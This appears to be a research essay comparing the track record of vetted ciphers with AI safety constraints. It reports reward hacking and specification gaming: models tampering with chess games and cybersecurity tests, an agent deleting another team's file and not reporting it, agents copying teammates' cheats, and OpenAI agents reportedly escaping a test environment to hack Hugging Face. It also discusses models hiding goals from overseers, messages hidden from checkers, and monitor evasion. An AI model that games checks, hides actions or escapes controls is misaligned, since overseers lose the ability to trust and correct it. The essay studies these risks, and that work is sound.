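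Later work has mostly confirmed the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that learn directly from people's preferences, without a separate reward model. Correcting for these methods' well-known bias toward long answers didn't stop the over-optimization and may have made it worse.

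*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds the amount of human checking to the picture. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the amount of optimization (roughly d²), the best achievable true score grows like

√min(log M, K)

Once the amount of optimization, K, exceeds log M, where M is the number of comparisons, further optimization gains nothing unless M increases. Doubling the amount of useful optimization requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million. Extra safety therefore takes the defender much more work here, whereas lengthening a cipher key takes very little.

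Collecting new judgments during training should help. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same optimization into k stages, with a freshly trained reward model for each, would add βd log k to the true score. They derived this from their formula under simplifying assumptions and didn't test it.

### Sudden failures in more capable agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, got a less reassuring result. They wrote nine flawed reward functions for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, managing an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing an Atari game. They trained agents of different sizes on these rewards and measured how well the agents did on the real goals.

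In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The real goal was to keep journeys short, but the reward was the average speed of all the cars. Small agents merged, which slowed the other drivers a little. Above a certain size, agents instead stopped the car on the slip road and left it there. Average speed rose because the many cars already on the motorway no longer had to make room, but the average journey became much longer because some passengers never reached their destinations.

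Pan and colleagues call such an abrupt change a phase transition, and they found one for four of the nine rewards. A fifth reward also led to worse results on the real goal, but without an abrupt change. Sorting the nine rewards by type of flaw gives a rough idea of which mistakes were dangerous.

| Flaw in the reward | Rewards tested | Real results got worse | Abrupt change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right quantities, wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
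| A different quantity in place of the real one | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Right quantity, measured in only one place | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Rewards with the wrong weights were usually harmless, but rewards that measured the wrong thing usually caused problems, though nine cases are too few for a firm conclusion. Whether a reward caused problems also depended on how the researchers made the agents more capable. One Atari reward caused no trouble as agents got larger, but real performance fell when they trained for longer.

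An auditor who tested the motorway reward on small agents would have seen cars merging sensibly and could not have predicted the change from the trend. Gao and colleagues' smooth curves don't contradict this, because their two language models differed in size but went wrong in much the same way, whereas Pan and colleagues' larger agents found a strategy that the smaller ones hadn't. All of Pan and colleagues' agents were small and their tasks were simulated, so the study shows that abrupt failures can happen, but not how common they are in today's models.

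### Current cheating rates

If specification gaming depended only on ability, the strongest models would now do it most, and some results from 2025 fit that prediction. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to win at chess against a program they couldn't beat. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to tamper with the game in 36 per cent of its 123 runs. Its successor, o3, did so in 88 per cent of its runs and never won fairly.

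In 2026, AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used an AI monitor to read records of models taking cybersecurity tests and flag any step that broke the rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all the models still tried to cheat, though nobody had prompted them to. AISI treats the cheating rates it found as minimum estimates because the monitor may miss cases.

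In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a broader comparison of 20 models. Each model worked through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and the company repeated every variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating included tampering with the scoring, reaching the goal in a way that undermined its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In a scenario that required freeing up space in shared storage, one agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

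The table combines rates from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* with others reported in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
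| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Small differences near the top of the table mean little. Each rate is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4 per cent. A single scenario could therefore account for the gap between Astra and Fable, but not for the gap between either of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which must have cheated in at least 16 scenarios to reach 62.8 per cent.

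All the models faced the same scenarios with the same loopholes, but their cheating rates differ by a factor of almost 80. The rates therefore reflect the models more than the specifications, and some of the most capable models available have the lowest rates.

### Finding a flaw and using it

An optimizer breaks a constraint only if it finds a flaw and then uses it. The rate of gaming is the product of two chances:

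rate of gaming = chance of finding a flaw × chance of using a flaw once found

Suppose an older model finds the flaw in 20 per cent of its runs and uses it in half of those, so it games the specification in 10 per cent of all runs. A newer model finds the flaw in 80 per cent of its runs but uses it in only 2 per cent of those, which is 1.6 per cent of all runs. The newer model looks safer, although it finds the flaw four times as often.

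There is some evidence that a model that is better at finding flaws isn't necessarily more likely to exploit them. In the Windows study by Kim, Lee and colleagues, GPT-6 Sol found more than four times as many flaws as Grok 4.7. In Gray Swan's tests, the slightly later GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 1.1 per cent of runs, compared with 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7. Finding flaws in Windows and spotting a loophole in a task are different skills, but an inability to find loopholes seems very unlikely to explain Sol's lower rate of cheating.

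The most likely explanation is training, since developers have been trying to reduce cheating. Gray Swan's figures can't prove this, because the models differ in many other ways and developers train them differently. A model might also behave better when it suspects it is being tested. But the results are evidence against the idea that more capable models must game their specifications more often.

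Low rates of cheating measured on one agent at a time may not last when agents work together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, in which agents could see their teammates' submissions. Agents that rarely cheated when alone cheated 94 per cent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

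Some of that increase must be due to ability, since the teammate's work shows where the flaw is. Two other results isolate inclination better. Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. Nearly all of them copied it when it was labelled as accepted, while 34 per cent still cheated when it was labelled as rejected by an AI reviewer. On a new problem with no earlier submissions to copy, 70 per cent of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record. A model's inclination to cheat can therefore change a great deal with its surroundings, even if its abilities stay the same.

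Training can also make models more inclined to misbehave. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously in other ways. This fits Gray Swan's warning that minor cheating is a bad sign for situations where more is at stake. Cawley (2026) puts that warning in the headline, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*.

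Researchers can measure the two chances separately only if they know where the flaws are. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants flaws in ordinary computing tasks so that a program can reliably detect when an agent exploits one. The same set-up can test whether an instruction against one kind of cheating also prevents kinds it doesn't mention. This matters because human auditors can only write rules against the loopholes they have thought of.

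The flaw also remains when the rate is low. At 0.8 per cent, a million runs of tasks like Gray Swan's would include about 8,000 cheats. AISI warns that the harm could grow even if the rate doesn't change, because more capable models may find ways to cheat that do more damage and are harder to detect. In July 2026, according to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

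## Does the inference from ciphers to safety constraints hold?

A company whose staff have checked its rules, and whose models rarely cheat in tests, may be tempted to treat those rules as settled. The history of broken ciphers suggests a reason not to:

1. Designs that competent people have vetted often contain flaws.
2. Stronger attackers find more of those flaws.
3. People vet AI safety constraints no better than they vet ciphers.
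4. A strong optimizer acts on a constraint as an attacker acts on a cipher.
5. Some failures are impossible to repair afterwards.

If all five are true, human audit alone is a weak reason to rely on a safety constraint.

### Where the argument comes from

The oldest part of the argument is a warning about overconfidence. Schneier (1998), in *Crypto-Gram*, told amateur designers that anyone "can create an algorithm that he himself can't break", and that the hard part is creating one that nobody else can break after years of analysis. At the time he was seeing about two new amateur ciphers a week. Cory Doctorow later named the remark Schneier's law, though Schneier notes in *Schneier's Law* that Charles Babbage had complained of the same overconfidence in 1864. Schneier's main point was that people fail to break their own cipher and then count the failure as evidence that it is secure.

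That remark is only about designers who review their own work. Schneier's remedy was years of analysis by the best cryptographers, so he was recommending expert audit. The argument above depends on the stronger claim that experts also miss a great deal, and the evidence for that comes from the competition records. *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis* comes closer to that claim. Schneier writes there that a competent cryptanalyst can break most weak designs after a short review, but that usually nobody looks again at the ones that survive, and that surviving the first review is no reason to trust them.

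The best-known case for bringing this attitude to AI is *AI safety mindset* (2017) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of very capable AI. He wants designers to presume that every safety scheme is flawed until it has survived a sustained attack. A bridge builder only needs one design that stands up, but a cipher must withstand every possible attack, and a run of failed attacks doesn't prove that it will. Yudkowsky thinks anyone who gives a powerful AI system a goal has a similar problem, because they implicitly claim that no unwanted outcome would score higher than the one they have in mind.

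One of his examples is a suggestion by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who thought that rewarding an AI for getting better at compressing its sensory data would lead it to do science and create art. Both activities reveal patterns that make data easier to compress. But the AI could score far higher by building a device that encrypts a long stream of zeros and then reveals the key. The data would look random until the AI received the key, and then the AI could compress it to almost nothing.

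Wei Dai, a computer engineer who wrote a widely used cryptographic library, made a historical argument in an online comment about research on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend). He pointed out that cryptographers took decades to define "security" precisely, and wrote that all the earliest public-key schemes that people deployed were broken. He expected alignment to take even longer because its concepts are harder to define and its experiments harder to run. He also worried that a plausible but unfinished method could do harm by making people feel safe enough to build more capable systems.

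Dai's claim about the early schemes needs a qualification, because RSA is one of them and people still use it. But RSA encryption as its inventors first published it involves no randomness, so an attacker can win the two-message game by encrypting both messages with the public key and seeing which result matches the ciphertext. Bleichenbacher's attack later broke a standard that did add randomness. Both attacks broke early ways of using RSA without solving the mathematical problem behind it. An approach to AI safety could likewise be sound even if its first versions fail, though that wouldn't help anyone who had relied on those versions.

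### Flaws and stronger attackers

The first premise is well supported for ciphers. Attackers broke a quarter of the post-quantum designs that had survived thirteen months of public scrutiny. The premise is almost trivially true of safety constraints written in English, so the important question is how many flaws worth exploiting a capable search would find in them.

The second premise is harder to quantify, because how much more a stronger attacker finds depends on the design. In 2026 even experts were poor judges of this. *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (March 2026), published four months before the attack on HAWK, notes that nobody had published a successful AI attack at the leading cryptography conferences. It infers that cryptographers did not yet consider AI viable for attacking algorithms, and describes their assessment as "grounded in deep domain expertise".

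By November, AI attacks had become cheap. In *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), including Xiaoyun Wang, whose team broke MD5, had teams of AI agents attack reduced versions of AES and of Keccak, the hash function behind SHA-3. The agents produced thirteen practical results for under $1,000 in model costs, not counting the computing power needed to run the attacks. One result solved a public challenge that had been open for fifteen years by finding two messages with the same 160-bit hash under six rounds of a small version of Keccak. That version normally has 22 rounds, so the full design is still unbroken.

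The models needed help to do this. When an earlier paper described an approach as blocked, they tended to give up, and when they worked only on theory, they made subtle mistakes. Liu and colleagues told the agents to proceed as if a way around the obstacle existed, and made them test each attack on a smaller version before extending the theory. An attacker's strength therefore depends on its instructions as well as the model. If a company tests a constraint against a model that gives up easily, the constraint will look stronger than it is.

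### Is an optimizer an attacker?

The fourth premise is the most disputed. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, argued in 2023 that intuitions from computer security are a poor guide to alignment. He pointed out that most fields aren't like security and that machine learning has many peculiarities that fit no older field. His main objection was that training has no opponent. Attackers adapt to a security product that blocks 99 per cent of new attacks, and soon it blocks almost none. But a training method that produces an AI with good values 99 per cent of the time will keep doing so, because the training algorithm doesn't change to defeat it.

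Pope accepts that some users try to make chatbots misbehave, but he observes that the chatbot usually isn't on their side. He also thinks perfect resistance is the wrong standard, since extreme pain or exhaustion could make anyone act badly, and we don't conclude from this that everyone has bad values. He would instead judge a person or an AI by whether they try to avoid situations that would corrupt their values.

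He is right about the training algorithm. But the 99 per cent in his example refers to training runs, and a constraint also has to withstand whatever the trained system does. Suppose a rule correctly judges 99 per cent of possible plans and wrongly approves the other 1 per cent. An agent that picks one plan at random has a 1 per cent chance of picking a wrongly approved one. An agent that looks through 100 unrelated plans has a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^100) of finding at least one, and with 500 plans the chance is over 99 per cent. If these bad plans score higher than the good ones, the agent will choose one even if it has no hostility towards the people who wrote the rule.

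Nate Soares of MIRI makes much the same point in a passage that Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, quoted in the discussion under *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* (2019). He writes that AI systems "need to be robust to intelligent searches for loopholes". Objectives often reach their highest values in strange, extreme cases, so a powerful search tends to end up there. Soares says explicitly that the difficulty isn't hostile AI.

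The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought that Yudkowsky had run two problems together. In comments under Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, on the website that hosted the essay, he separated them:

- You optimize a system for X, and X turns out not to be what you wanted.
- You optimize a system for X, but get one that pursues a different goal, Y.

Christiano found it reasonable to assume that a powerful optimizer will optimize well, but he said the essay hadn't shown why a system with the wrong goal would be like an intelligent adversary. Yudkowsky answered that a sufficiently advanced system with the wrong goal might pretend to pursue the intended one. People who fixed the differences they could see between the two goals would then learn little about the differences that remained.

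Experiments already provide evidence that optimizers find loopholes without being hostile. For example, Pan and colleagues' traffic agents parked a car on the slip road. The claim that a system will conceal its goals and work against its overseers goes further, and the history of ciphers provides no evidence for or against it, because a cipher's attackers are hostile from the start.

*Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* (2024) tries to close this gap. It calls a situation adversarial if developers would be better off with a less capable system. This can happen when they wrongly assume, for example, that they have removed everything harmful from the training data, because a more capable system is more likely to learn what they hoped to keep from it. A companion post, *Where Does Adversarial Pressure Come From?*, gives the example of deleting a dangerous subject from the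 data so conspicuously that a clever system could work out what was missing. This is a good reason to think that false assumptions become more dangerous as systems improve, but it doesn't show that the system would want to exploit them, which is the point in dispute.

### Avoiding the contest

In the main post of *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, Ben Pace argues that making an AI system more powerful also strengthens any part of it that is working against its developers. Seeing more of what the system does may not help. If prison staff start watching the prisoners who work in one office block, the prisoners will do better work there and dig their tunnel from another.

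Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, replied that "we can just not build powerful adversarial optimizers". He would prefer to build systems that try to do what people want. If that proved impossible, people could limit the systems' power or not build them. He thought that trying to secure a hostile system more capable than its developers should be the last resort.

Bensinger answered that Yudkowsky has the same aim. *AI safety mindset* says that the first line of defence is an AI that doesn't want to hurt anyone, and that in a contest with a superhuman adversary, "the winning move is not to play". Yudkowsky proposes asking whether a system would cause harm if it knew everything and could do anything. If it would, he considers the design wrong, however well its other safeguards might work. Shah agreed that everyone wanted to avoid the contest. They disagree about how hard that is, and about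 whether there is time for methods that would still work if AI abilities suddenly jumped.

This weakens the comparison with ciphers but doesn't make auditing easier. If safety depends on a system not looking for loopholes, somebody has to establish that it isn't. Shah acknowledges that a detector for hostile systems would have to be extremely reliable, because a single miss could let one develop. He adds that nothing would be trying to fool the detector until a hostile system had developed. Even so, people would be auditing the system's aims instead of its rules, which they have much less experience doing.

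### Reading a rule for its purpose

A language model may be able to recognize that a strange request is part of an attack, whereas a cipher carries out the same steps on every input. A model instructed not to delete a backup without approval may also refuse to overwrite it with blanks, because it understands what the rule is for. Shah expects capable systems to need this kind of common sense anyway, since one that pursued a simple goal literally would keep making useless mistakes. Reading rules this way could make many gaps in their wording harmless, which is the best reason to think the cipher record is too pessimistic a guide to AI safety constraints.

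But a model that interprets its instructions is open to attacks that would be useless against a cipher. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report that many successful attacks on language models rely on role-play, long conversations or social engineering. These attacks change how the model interprets its situation. Even without an attacker, the model has to work out what a rule is for, and Zhang, Sleight and colleagues found that capable judges often disagreed about what a written principle required. A model could also understand a rule's purpose and ignore it. Low cheating rates suggest that developers can train models to follow a rule's purpose, at least in the situations tested.

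### Layers and revisions

Even if people vet individual constraints no better than ciphers, they may be able to combine several of them. A company can train a model to avoid an action and also filter its outputs, monitor its behaviour and require a person's approval. If three constraints each have a 25 per cent chance of containing a flaw that the model can exploit, and the flaws are independent, the chance that all three contain one is 0.25³, or about 1.6 per cent.

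Independence is difficult to achieve. Suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance that all three layers depend on the same false assumption. The chance of total failure becomes 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.016, or about 11 per cent, and no number of extra layers of this kind can bring it below 10 per cent. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a 2017 dialogue by Yudkowsky, describes a programmer who wants to protect a file of passwords by encrypting it. The computer needs the key to check the passwords, so it has to store the key somewhere, and an attacker can steal that too. A better design lets the computer check a password without storing it. Two AI filters trained on the same list of known attacks may likewise fail together.

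An extra part can even make a system weaker. *AI safety mindset* describes how the designers of the German Enigma machine added a reflector, which sent each letter back through the rotors a second time. This made the cipher more complicated, but it also meant that no letter could encrypt to itself, which codebreakers found very useful.

Companies can also revise constraints much faster than the world can replace a cipher. In *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, Pace attributes this argument to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who expected people to change a bad objective quickly once it caused problems. Pace thinks this works for accidents but not for adversaries, because a powerful intruder is already inside and acting against people by the time they notice it. Shah hopes that AI systems will fail in smaller ways first, so that people can see which cases they overlooked. The escape of OpenAI agents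 from a test environment in July 2026 was a warning of this kind. But Shah's view depends on AI improving gradually, and he said he would be much less optimistic if he expected sudden jumps.

A warning helps only if people can fix the underlying fault. Schneier had a client with no training in cryptography who insisted on designing his own cipher. Schneier's company broke it in a day, then broke the client's repaired version in two days. In another of his stories, a cryptographer grew tired of an amateur who kept returning with repairs. He laid three envelopes on the table, each containing a different attack, and told the amateur to take one and not come back until he had discovered the other two. *Security Mindset* draws the general lesson that a designer can keep finding and patching weak points forever without reaching a secure design. Repairs can work, though, when someone understands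 the cause, as when adding one name to one message fixed the Needham–Schroeder protocol.

Some failures can't be repaired in either field. Replacing a broken cipher doesn't protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded, and changing a rule doesn't restore data that an agent has destroyed. How serious this is depends on what the system can do. Developers can learn from the mistakes of an agent that can only draft documents for a person to read, but they may not get that chance with one that controls critical equipment.

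Christiano also noted that some approaches to AI safety would fail for mundane reasons, such as making systems a hundred times as expensive to run, and he gave those problems priority over flaws that only a determined adversary would expose. He guessed that the same order would have made sense in the early days of cryptography, when people first needed workable ideas. This is a sensible way to organise research, but it does not justify relying on the early ideas before anyone has seriously attacked them.

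### Where the comparison is too kind to AI

So far most of the differences have favoured AI, but at least four favour ciphers.

Schneier remarks that "given enough rounds, pretty much anything is secure". Nobody knows a way to strengthen rules about behaviour as easily as extra rounds strengthen a cipher. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, analyse a design in which one model proposes answers and another accepts or rejects them. They prove that if each model meets its own requirement, the pair meets both. But the checking model is about as complex as the one it checks, and they think this may be unavoidable. They also discuss an earlier theorem in which a model hides messages in its answers that a checker with limited computing power can't detect. They point out that the theorem lets the attacker alter both the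 model and the definition of harm, so it may not apply to ordinary systems.

Optimists about constraints reply that some limits make harm much harder with little loss of usefulness. A small budget and a one-day deadline hardly affect an agent that books travel, but they rule out any harmful plan that needs a lot of money or several months. However, the most valuable tasks may also need large budgets and several months. Cryptographers can estimate how much work another cipher round adds for an attacker using known methods, but nobody can say how much harder a deadline makes it to cause harm.

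**Definitions.** Villa and colleagues also propose a security game for AI. The attacker chooses a prompt and its context, and may be allowed to inspect the model. The model answers, and the attacker wins if the answer fails a test, φ, of whether it is helpful and harmless. The attacker's advantage is

Pr[attacker wins] − (1 − p)

Here p is the chance of an acceptable answer when nobody is attacking. If p is 0.98 and an attacker can get an unacceptable answer 30 per cent of the time, the attacker's advantage is 0.30 − 0.02, or 0.28.

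This looks like the two-message game for ciphers, but a program can't check the result. Villa and colleagues assume that φ exists, and say that no algorithm can define correctness or usefulness for general-purpose systems. For example, if someone asks when their next meeting is, the answer "after your current one" is correct but useless.

Researchers often lack a precise definition of harm, so they ask another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues warn that a defence whose filter resembles the judge can score almost perfectly because both miss the same attacks. Even a precise definition wouldn't be enough. Researchers have spent a decade on a well-defined problem in which an attacker may change each pixel of an image very slightly to fool a classifier, and it remains largely unsolved.

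Some constraints have clear tests. A program can check whether an agent deleted a file without a recorded approval, or whether it contacted an outside network. The comparison with ciphers is closest for rules like these, and people can audit such rules more reliably than they can audit a rule against causing harm.

AES has not changed since it became a standard, so each year of failed attacks adds to the evidence about the same design. According to Rando and colleagues, many leading AI models change without any announcement, and researchers can't be sure which version they tested. The tools and other agents around a model change too. A safety rule's wording may stay the same for years, but its track record comes from particular systems, so some of the evidence has to be gathered again for each new model.

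**Independent attackers.** Ciphers have a shortage of skilled attackers too. Schneier says that cryptographers choose targets that are interesting or likely to lead to a publication, and that his own team spent over 1,000 hours analysing Twofish, its entry in the AES competition. But anyone can download a cipher and attack it. Outsiders can usually reach a commercial AI model only through an interface that its developer controls, and they can't reach agents that work inside the company.

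Chatbots may be an exception, because they have millions of users, many of whom try to get around the rules. Rando and colleagues found that human attackers did better than automated methods at finding the worst cases. But most users who try to break the rules want a chatbot to say something forbidden, and their attempts reveal little about how an agent would treat a constraint on its own work.

AI systems could eventually make up for the shortage. Liu and colleagues hope to have agents examine every new cipher before anyone uses it. They think cryptanalysis suits AI unusually well because its goals are exact and a program can check success immediately. Many safety constraints have neither feature, so AI will probably improve the review of ciphers sooner than the review of constraints.

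### Which premises carry the conclusion

The premises don't all do the same work, and the argument can survive without some of them.

| Premise | How well supported | If it were false |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted designs often contain flaws | Well | The argument would fail |
| Stronger attackers find more | Well in general, but nobody knows how many more | Past failure rates would be a fair guide to the future |
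| People vet constraints no better than ciphers | Well for single constraints, less so for layered ones | An audit might deserve more trust than the cipher record suggests |
| An optimizer acts like an attacker | Well for searching, poorly for hostility | Flaws would matter mainly by accident |
| Some failures are impossible to repair | Depends on what the system can do | Companies could rely on constraints and fix them as they went along |

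The conclusion depends mainly on three claims: vetted designs often have flaws, constraints get no better vetting than ciphers, and optimizers search for whatever scores well. It doesn't require AI systems to be hostile. If they did become hostile and capable, the conclusion would be too mild, because a system could behave well throughout an audit and exploit a flaw later.

Pope and Shah could accept the case against relying on human audit alone. They are more confident about AI than Yudkowsky because of how developers can train models and what the models will then try to do. Layered safeguards, monitoring and quick revisions also give reasons for confidence beyond people reading a rule and finding nothing wrong with it. The strongest objections to the comparison with ciphers therefore leave the case against relying on audit alone largely intact.

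The largest open question is whether a model that reads rules for their purpose will keep doing so as it gets better at finding ways around them. If it does, many of the flaws that auditors miss may never matter. The history of ciphers can't settle this, because ciphers don't interpret rules.

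## Which cryptographic practices carry over to AI safety specifications?

Cryptographers expect some of their designs to fail and plan for it. Knodel (2026) writes in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that cryptography is "designed around the possibility of its own obsolescence". Some of the resulting habits would also suit AI safety specifications, and AI companies have already adopted a few of them.

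### Competitions and rewards for attackers

Open competitions like NIST's expose many flaws quickly. In the post-quantum competition, outsiders broke nearly a third of the designs in thirteen months.

Bernstein added rules to the CAESAR competition to make its results more reliable. The judges based their decisions on published analyses, and private lobbying could disqualify an entry. Designers also had to explain how someone could hide a weakness in their cipher. Bernstein planned for the competition to take five years, but it took six, partly because cryptanalysts wanted more time.

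He can think of many more failures among algorithms that people chose without a competition. But he also lists ways a competition can increase the risk, and most of these probably have an equivalent for AI rules.

| Source of risk | Example from cryptography | Likely equivalent for AI rules |
|---|---|---|
| Judges reward speed | Serpent had a bigger security margin than Rijndael but lost on performance, so later designers kept their margins thin | Rules that rarely interrupt useful work beat stricter ones |
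| Too many entries for the experts available | eSTREAM asked attackers to focus on 10 of 27 designs. F-FCSR wasn't one of them, but it won a place and then broke | Auditors study the famous rules and skip the rest |
| The judges overlook a kind of attack | NIST accepted that AES software didn't leak secrets through its running time, which was wrong | A rule passes in a test environment but fails with real tools |
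| Someone wants a weak winner | The NSA's internal history says it pressed IBM for a 48-bit DES key and settled for 56 | A company prefers rules that its products already satisfy |
| Attackers benefit from a steady supply of failures | Academics can publish papers about each broken design and its replacement | Testing firms earn more if problems keep appearing |

Bernstein suggests keeping the security goals simple, recording which lines of attack the experts haven't explored, and continuing the analysis until attacks stop improving. Keeping a record of unexplored attacks for an AI specification would take little effort and would show later reviewers where to start.

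AI has no close equivalent of these competitions. Each company writes its own specification, and no organisation like NIST collects rival entries and chooses between them. But companies do publish specifications and invite comments. OpenAI says its public Model Spec gives people "something concrete to examine, question, and improve". OpenAI used feedback on the first version when it revised the document in early 2025, and it keeps a growing set of difficult cases that the document doesn't fully address. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reported a survey of over 1,000 people, who largely agreed with the Model Spec. The company changed some rules where respondents disagreed.

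These revisions followed outside criticism of a specification. However, a survey measures whether people like a rule, and a popular rule can still be easy to get around.

Companies also pay attackers, but mainly for defeating their products and safeguards. The safety bug bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March covers hijacked agents, leaks of company secrets and ways around account restrictions. Its list of targets doesn't include flaws in the Model Spec. Rewards go up to $7,500, according to Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*. A separate programme pays for a universal jailbreak, a single method that reliably defeats a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons. OpenAI doubled that programme's top reward to $50,000 in 2026.

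That matches one of the prizes for breaking SIKE. But Decru's attack began as an attempt to build on SIDH, so money may not attract the person with the right idea.

The rules of a bounty also affect what it finds. To earn a reward from OpenAI for hijacking an agent with hidden text, a researcher must show that the method works at least half the time. This spares OpenAI from investigating flukes, but real attackers can try repeatedly. A method that works 5 per cent of the time has a 64 per cent chance of working at least once in 20 independent attempts (1 − 0.95^20).

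A bounty for a specification would work best with a narrow rule. A company could publish the program that enforces the rule against deleting backups without approval, along with a simulated computer system. Anyone who destroys the backup while the program reports full compliance would win. The organisers control the simulation, so they can check the result without arguing about what the rule means, which they could not do with a rule such as "avoid causing harm".

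### What would a weakened constraint be?

Attacks on weakened versions of a cipher show its security margin, which is three rounds for AES. Designers can choose how much margin to include. Bernstein thinks that eight rounds of Salsa20, his own cipher, are enough to make known attacks take 2^128 operations, but he recommends 20. He says that requiring every cipher to have twice as many rounds as it seems to need would prevent most breaks. This wouldn't prevent attacks that measure a program's running time, which work against any number of rounds.

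Testing an AI constraint in this way requires a setting that makes it gradually weaker and changes nothing else. Some constraints have one.

| Constraint | Weakened version | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| An agent may spend at most $100 | Raise the limit to $1,000, then $10,000 | The lowest limit at which the agent can do serious damage |
| A monitor reads every command | It reads half of them, then a tenth | How much planted misconduct gets through |
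| A learned reward model scores the answers | Use a smaller reward model | How much optimization it takes before true quality falls |
| "Avoid causing harm" | None that is clearly the same rule but weaker | Nothing comparable |

If an agent cannot do serious damage until its limit reaches $10,000, a $100 limit has a hundredfold safety margin. That margin is easier to interpret than a report that the agent did no damage with $100.

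Gao and colleagues came closest to testing such a margin. They varied the size of the reward model and measured how much optimization each model withstood. But a margin measured with one AI system may be much smaller for the next. Pan and colleagues' traffic agents, for example, changed strategy abruptly above a certain size.

This practice has no counterpart for broad rules written in English. Deleting half the sentences from a rule produces a different rule, and nobody can say how many added sentences would make a loophole twice as hard to find.

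### Two layers and the dispute over dropping one

When a browser connects to a website, the two computers first agree on a secret key. In a hybrid exchange, they do this once with elliptic curves and once with ML-KEM, then combine the results, so an attacker has to break both methods. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has approved several such combinations, according to its *Protocol Action*. The IETF's *Document Action* describes the goal as remaining secure even if someone defeats all but one of the components.

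*ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (Connolly, 2026) reports formal proofs that the exchange stays secure while at least one component is unbroken. The extra layer also takes little space, since the usual elliptic-curve key adds 32 bytes to the 1,184-byte public key for the middle version of ML-KEM.

How much the second layer helps depends on whether the two tend to fail together. Suppose each has a 25 per cent chance of containing a fatal flaw, which is about the failure rate of the post-quantum designs that had survived their first round. The chance that both fail is

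P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails if the first does)

If the failures are independent, the second factor is also 25 per cent. If they are correlated, it is higher.

| Chance that the second layer fails if the first does | Chance that both fail | Risk removed by the second layer |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (independent) | 6.25% | 75% |
| 40% | 10% | 60% |
| 60% | 15% | 40% |
| 100% (same flaw) | 25% | None |

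The last row fits the four code-based designs that a single paper broke, because combining any two of them would have been useless. Elliptic curves and lattices use different mathematics, so they should be less likely to fail together.

Even so, the IETF is about to publish a version of the TLS key exchange that uses ML-KEM alone. The proposal failed to win consensus in December 2025 but passed in July 2026 (Ivezic, 2026, *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call*). The working group's chairs put support among established participants and recognised experts at "roughly 7/10". By October the document was waiting for its final edit. The IETF recommends the main hybrid, but has not said whether ML-KEM alone is suitable for general use.

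Supporters of using ML-KEM alone want smaller messages and only one key-exchange method to run. Some government purchasing rules call for ML-KEM alone, and the standards groups for mobile phones and Wi-Fi wanted a stable document to refer to. Some supporters add that no known attack gains much from the structure of ML-KEM's lattices.

Bernstein replies on the cr.yp.to blog that having no known attack doesn't protect against unknown ones. He compares the older layer to a seatbelt, which people wear even though they don't expect to crash. The software can fail as well as the mathematics. Kyber's reference software has needed three rounds of emergency patches because its running time could reveal secrets. Ivezic thinks publishing the document was defensible, but he takes the objection seriously because attackers are already recording encrypted traffic. If ML-KEM fails, they could read every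 recorded session that relied on it alone.

Since then, Anthropic's lattice results and the December notices have raised doubts about both layers. Neither is known to have failed in the hybrid, and doubts about one are a reason to keep the other. But the layers are less independent than their mathematics suggests, because AI systems are now searching for flaws in both. CIRG still encourages hybrids whose layers have different mathematical foundations, and wants standards bodies to approve more varied designs even if they are less efficient.

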